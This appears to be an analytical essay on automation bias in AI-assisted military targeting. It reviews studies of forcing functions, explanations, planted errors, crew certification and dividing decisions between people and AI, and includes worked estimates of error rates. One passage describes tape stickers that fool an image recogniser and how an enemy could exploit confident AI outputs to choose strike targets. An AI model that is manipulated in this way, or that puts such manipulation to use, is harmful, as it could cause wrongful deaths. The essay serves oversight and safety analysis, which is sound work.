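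Pentagon guidance that took effect in September treats AI-generated code as unverified and makes developers fully accountable for it. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for targeting could treat an AI-generated label as unverified until someone had checked it against other evidence, but it would also need to require a record of what that person saw.

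Government record-keeping guidance may help investigators establish what a chatbot said. FedScoop reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep a record of their AI use and its results if they rely on those results in decisions. This seems to cover the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship. Investigators would need the saved answer because asking the chatbot again might produce a different one, especially if the developer had since updated the model.

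Records of how long a file was open may not show how carefully it was reviewed. An analyst can leave a file open for ten minutes while answering the phone, and an experienced officer may recognise a decoy in five seconds. Officers who know they are being recorded may also reject valid targets more often if they fear blame only for wrong strikes. Much of the material will also be secret. An inspector general or a court with access could use it, but the families of the dead would depend on someone in government choosing to look.

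## What reduces misplaced trust, and what does it cost?

A useful remedy has to stop people from following wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice, and it takes time to use. Researchers have tested most remedies on students, doctors or paid online participants, so the claim that these remedies would help soldiers is largely an inference.

### Judging before seeing the advice

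An analyst who classifies a truck before the software's label appears can't anchor on that label. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this design and two others, called cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before accepting an answer. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

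When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% without one. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with a forcing function and 8% without. People with no AI found it in 49%, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

Forcing functions also brought no significant gain in overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. As a rough estimate from these figures, for every 100 meals, people using them gave about five more right answers on the 25 where the AI was wrong and about four fewer on the 75 where it was right. A headquarters that considers a wrong strike much worse than a missed one might accept that trade-off, but a missile-defence crew probably should not.

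The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. For 600 targets, the wait would take five hours of one reviewer's time. Answering first could take much longer, because the analyst has to do the work the software was meant to save.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies and describe mixed results for having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In one medical study, showing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses overall but misled doctors more when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first tended either to stick to their own answer or, if the AI had agreed with them, to trust it too much afterwards. In another study, people relied more on the AI when they had little time for the final decision, and more on themselves when they had longer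 to look beforehand. A rushed first judgement may therefore do little to protect an analyst from misplaced trust.

This evidence is all civilian. The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, but no group of cadets saw the advice first, so their low error rate can't show that the order helped.

People may also dislike forcing functions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which adapts them to AI-written text, reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. The meal experiment only partly supports this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their lower ratings for trust and preference could have arisen by chance.

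### Making people give a reason

Software could block approval until the analyst types a reason, apart from the label, to think the truck is hostile. "The software is usually right" would not count as such a reason.

The closest evidence comes from civilian experiments on accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one by Skitka's group in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a separate tracking task. Romeo and Conti's review includes a study of hiring software in which stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked, but telling them that the AI could make errors did. So a general reminder of responsibility may achieve little, and a commander who holds analysts accountable for speed can't expect the benefit that Skitka's group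 found.

Neither experiment tested requiring a typed reason. If typing one takes 30 seconds, it takes as much time as the enforced wait, and busy analysts will soon have a stock phrase ready. The rule has to cover both approvals and rejections, or accepting the AI's advice will be easier than rejecting it.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Developers often propose that an AI should explain its advice so that people can spot its mistakes. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and can make misplaced trust worse. In one study, heatmaps showed radiologists which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Other studies found that complex explanations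 overloaded people, while very simple ones made them more vulnerable to wrong advice.

The review selected studies that examined over-reliance, so it can't establish how often explanations help in general. It does suggest that a military buyer could test whether an explanation lets the analyst check the software's advice. An explanation such as "long cylindrical objects under tarpaulin" only describes what the software detected. One that links to the radar track and the patrol report lets the analyst check the advice, if she has time to open them.

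A confidence score is a shorter kind of explanation. Some of Buçinca's participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In the fact-checking experiments in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; working paper revised August 2026), however, people were right about 68.9% of statements without AI help and 72.3% when they saw the AI's probability that a statement was true. A simpler "stoplight" display with three possible values did just as well, at 72.5%.

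A stoplight takes almost no effort to read, which makes it attractive for a crowded military screen. But these probabilities were accurate because the researchers had checked them against known answers. With the overconfident Air Force recogniser, the stoplight would have stayed red and misled its users.

### Software that raises objections

A "reflection machine" asks the user questions about the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that it could ask why the system reached its conclusion, what else could explain the evidence and what it might have overlooked. For the truck, it might ask the analyst what she would expect to see if the driver were a farmer. The researchers expect people to defer to it less than to ordinary advice because it asks questions instead of asserting facts.

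A "defeater" is a specific objection to the AI's advice. One kind casts doubt on the data behind the advice, such as a warning that a satellite image is seven years old. Another is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a school website that gives the target's address. Jovchevski and colleagues think the second kind is better suited to countering automation bias.

Both ideas are mainly proposals. Researchers are exploring reflection machines in medicine and public safety, and Palantir's function for disqualifying Maven targets resembles a defeater. The closest thing to a wartime trial is discouraging. According to CNN, commanders set aside the warnings about old records before the opening strikes on Iran.

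Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reflection takes time, that answering the questions can become a routine, and that too many objections can overload people. Even good software can cause this overload. Suppose a defeater objects to 80% of wrong targets and 20% of sound ones. On a list of 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, it would raise 212 objections, of which only 16 would be justified. Investigating them all at 20 minutes each would take staff about 71 hours, or under five hours for each wrong strike prevented, which seems worthwhile. But about 12 in every 13 objections would be unfounded, so officers may start to check them less carefully.

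### Planted errors and practice failures

People are bad at finding things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Airport security services respond by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A military could similarly slip labels it knows are false into an analyst's work. To test for omission errors too, it could add clips of launchers left unlabelled, as if the software had missed them.

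Planted errors also measure how well people check. If an analyst catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. A unit at war may never learn what its real targets were, so few other methods could give it this figure.

Planting five false labels per 100 adds only 5% to the workload. But analysts who expect more false labels may reject more true ones, and they may learn to recognise the planted ones. A planted target could also end up on the real strike list, as test data got into NORAD's live computers in 1979, so the software would have to remove each planted label as soon as the analyst had answered. The airport practice is civilian, and it doesn't show how well planted errors would work with AI-labelled drone video.

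Training that includes system failures lets people experience the AI being wrong before it matters. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more afterwards, though still not completely. In a study that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do. A unit should therefore show trainees a realistic mix of successes and failures, because a course of only failures would teach them to reject good advice.

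One incident illustrates Hawley's argument about drilling Patriot crews to respond to the screen. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person had to take a deliberate step before they could fire. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group drawing on Hawley's work, a tactical director then ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The director either did not know or forgot that this would trigger an automatic engagement, which led to the second fatal Patriot shootdown. In other accounts, an operator approved the shot. If ARI's account is right, a safeguard meant to restore human control helped to cause a death because the crew had not practised with it enough.

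### Certifying crews and labelling reports

CSET recommends that anyone who uses decision-support software in lethal operations pass an exam for their role, and that whole units be certified repeatedly. Its guidance describes no experiment that measures how many errors this prevents, and the number can't be worked out from the comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews either.

A certificate also goes out of date when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, when it sent them an update with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Within months, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who started with a capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly weaker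 ones. Armies would therefore do well to certify analysts on each system and again after each major update. One day per quarter would take up about 1.5% of an analyst's working time.

It is much easier to label a report as written with help from AI, which wasn't done for the report about the Chinese ship. But civilian experiments give little reason to expect that a label alone would make people rely less on the advice. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it. In Klingbeil's experiment, people followed advice more when it was described as AI-generated.

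A general label will also become uninformative once staff use AI to format nearly every report. A specific label such as "A chatbot identified this cargo from the manifest; nobody has checked it" would be more useful, because the reader would know which claim to doubt and how to test it. Writing such labels takes more effort, since the analyst has to keep track of where each sentence came from.

### Letting the AI decide the easy cases

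Most of these remedies try to make people check more, but Agarwal and colleagues ask which cases people should decide at all. In their first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with small payments for accuracy. They could search the web and saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

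Let x be that probability and V(x) the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing it. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability x if x is above one half, or 1 − x if it is below. If V(x) is lower, letting the AI decide alone improves accuracy.

People beat the AI on uncertain cases. When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, they were right 62% of the time, because they could look things up. But they did worse than the AI when it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%, more because they overrated their own knowledge than because they ignored the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement that it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50%.

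The policy calculated to be best lets the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and gives people the uncertain ones. A second experiment compared five arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see the three-value stoplight | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without help | 74.7% |
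| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

The AI deciding every case alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's view of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The best policy also more than halved the time people spent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, even the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

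If this policy were applied directly to targeting, software would order strikes on trucks it rated 70% likely to be hostile. That would be indefensible, first because the experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed enemy, neither a person nor software should order a strike when the target is less than 95% likely to be hostile. Agarwal and colleagues' method can weight the two mistakes differently, and the cut-off for automatic strikes would then be far higher.

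A higher cut-off would still depend on accurate probabilities. The researchers calibrated theirs on about 42,000 statements with known answers, and nobody on Wikipedia was trying to fool GPT-4o. An army has few verified targets to calibrate on, and its enemy wants the software to be confidently wrong. ARI cites research in which pieces of tape made an image recogniser mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If confident cases went straight to a strike, an enemy who discovered such a trick could choose who was hit. Removing the person would also turn decision support into an autonomous weapon, which raises legal and moral objections.

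Part of the policy is already in use, though. Analysts mostly look at the vehicles a recogniser has drawn boxes around, so the software in effect decides the other cases alone. In the invented example, it drew no box around 9,330 of 10,000 vehicles, and 20 of those belonged to the enemy. Automating confident rejections is easier to accept because a mistake doesn't directly kill the person misjudged, although a missed launcher may kill someone else. Automatic fire at incoming missiles can also be defensible, because there is little time and usually nobody on board. For a strike on people, the finding about effort matters more than the policy. Analysts may check least when the software is most confident, which is when an enemy's deception would do the most damage.

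### Proposals for institutions

Even a careful analyst can't make up for software bought for the wrong job. CSET wants commanders to set when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system. It also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer who teaches colleagues about the limits of its AI systems and reports errors to a higher authority, as safety officers already do with accidents.

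ARI wants Congress to require that AI systems prove robust and meet other standards before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI would also require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Its evidence for the five-second minimum includes a laboratory study of drivers. The rule would change little for targeting staffs, since even the officers who described approving Lavender's names took about 20 seconds on each.

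The War on the Rocks article argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements should remain human, before the software is fully built into their targeting. It distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. In its example, an enemy commander is a lawful target, but killing him would end secret ceasefire talks in which he is involved. The article accepts that the division between human and AI judgements could change as AI improves, and expects governments to place more trust in the technology than they are comfortable with today.

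| Proposal | Failure it might prevent | Failure it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope (CSET) | Using desert-trained software in snow | An outdated record in an approved area |
| Responsible-AI officers and incident reports (CSET) | A second false report from the same chatbot | The first one, and errors nobody discovers |
| Certification before purchase (ARI) | Buying a recogniser trained on a single sensor angle | A new enemy decoy, or a later update |
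| Agreement on human judgements (War on the Rocks) | Software deciding to strike during peace talks | A person who approves without looking |

Scope limits look like the best place to start, because a commander can impose them without waiting for Congress or an ally. Setting them requires knowing where the software fails, which its model card should list. Certification is more awkward because it can delay improvements. Maven needed retraining in Ukraine, and fully certifying every new version could leave troops using the older, worse one for months. A short test on local images before each update would be a reasonable compromise.

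An officer who reports a commander's errors needs some protection from that commander. The Pentagon's recent cuts to its civilian-harm staff show how easily such posts can disappear.

### How one unit might combine them

Suppose, using invented rates, that a unit runs the recogniser from the earlier example on 10,000 vehicles, 200 of which belong to the enemy. Half the vehicles pass in clear air, where the recogniser wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and half in dust, where it wrongly flags 9%. The commander forbids anyone to nominate targets from its alerts in dust. A first reviewer classifies each remaining vehicle before seeing the recogniser's label, and rejects 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones. A second reviewer, who sees patrol reports and radar tracks but not the first reviewer's answer, rejects 60% of the remaining false alerts and 5% of the remaining true ones.

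| Stage | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Clear air only | 90 | 49 | 65% |
| After the first reviewer | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| After the second reviewer | 77 | 4 | 95% |

The unit just reaches the 95% threshold for a planned strike. If the first review takes five minutes and the second takes ten, the work needs about 27 hours. A single five-minute review of all 670 alerts would need 56 hours, so limiting the scope saves more time than the second review adds. The main drawback of the stricter procedure is that it misses more targets. It keeps only 77 enemy vehicles, whereas the single review would have kept 162, along with 98 false alerts. If the other 85 vehicles include rocket launchers, soldiers may die because of the unit's caution.

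The other remedies help keep these rates from falling. Analysts practise on failures before they qualify, and planted labels show whether they are still catching 80% of errors. If the first reviewer's rate fell to 40%, only about 87% of the final approvals would be right, and the unit should pause planned strikes until it knew why. Reports to headquarters include a note identifying any claim that rests on AI alone.

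Four harmless vehicles still get through. They may be the ones that look hostile in every source, such as a farmer's truck that spent the night beside a depot. If both reviewers consult a database that wrongly lists a school as a naval base, they are not independent, and the 95% figure is too high. The unit also misses the 100 enemy vehicles in the dust unless it finds them some other way, and a new decoy could quickly make the clear-air figures unreliable.

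The commander can also cancel these checks. On the first day of a war, with 1,000 targets waiting, he may drop the second review and ignore the results from the planted labels. As a precaution, the unit can decide beforehand that when time runs short, it will remove targets from the list before it drops any checks. The commander could still break that rule, but he would have to do it openly, and the officers around him would know which checks he had dropped.
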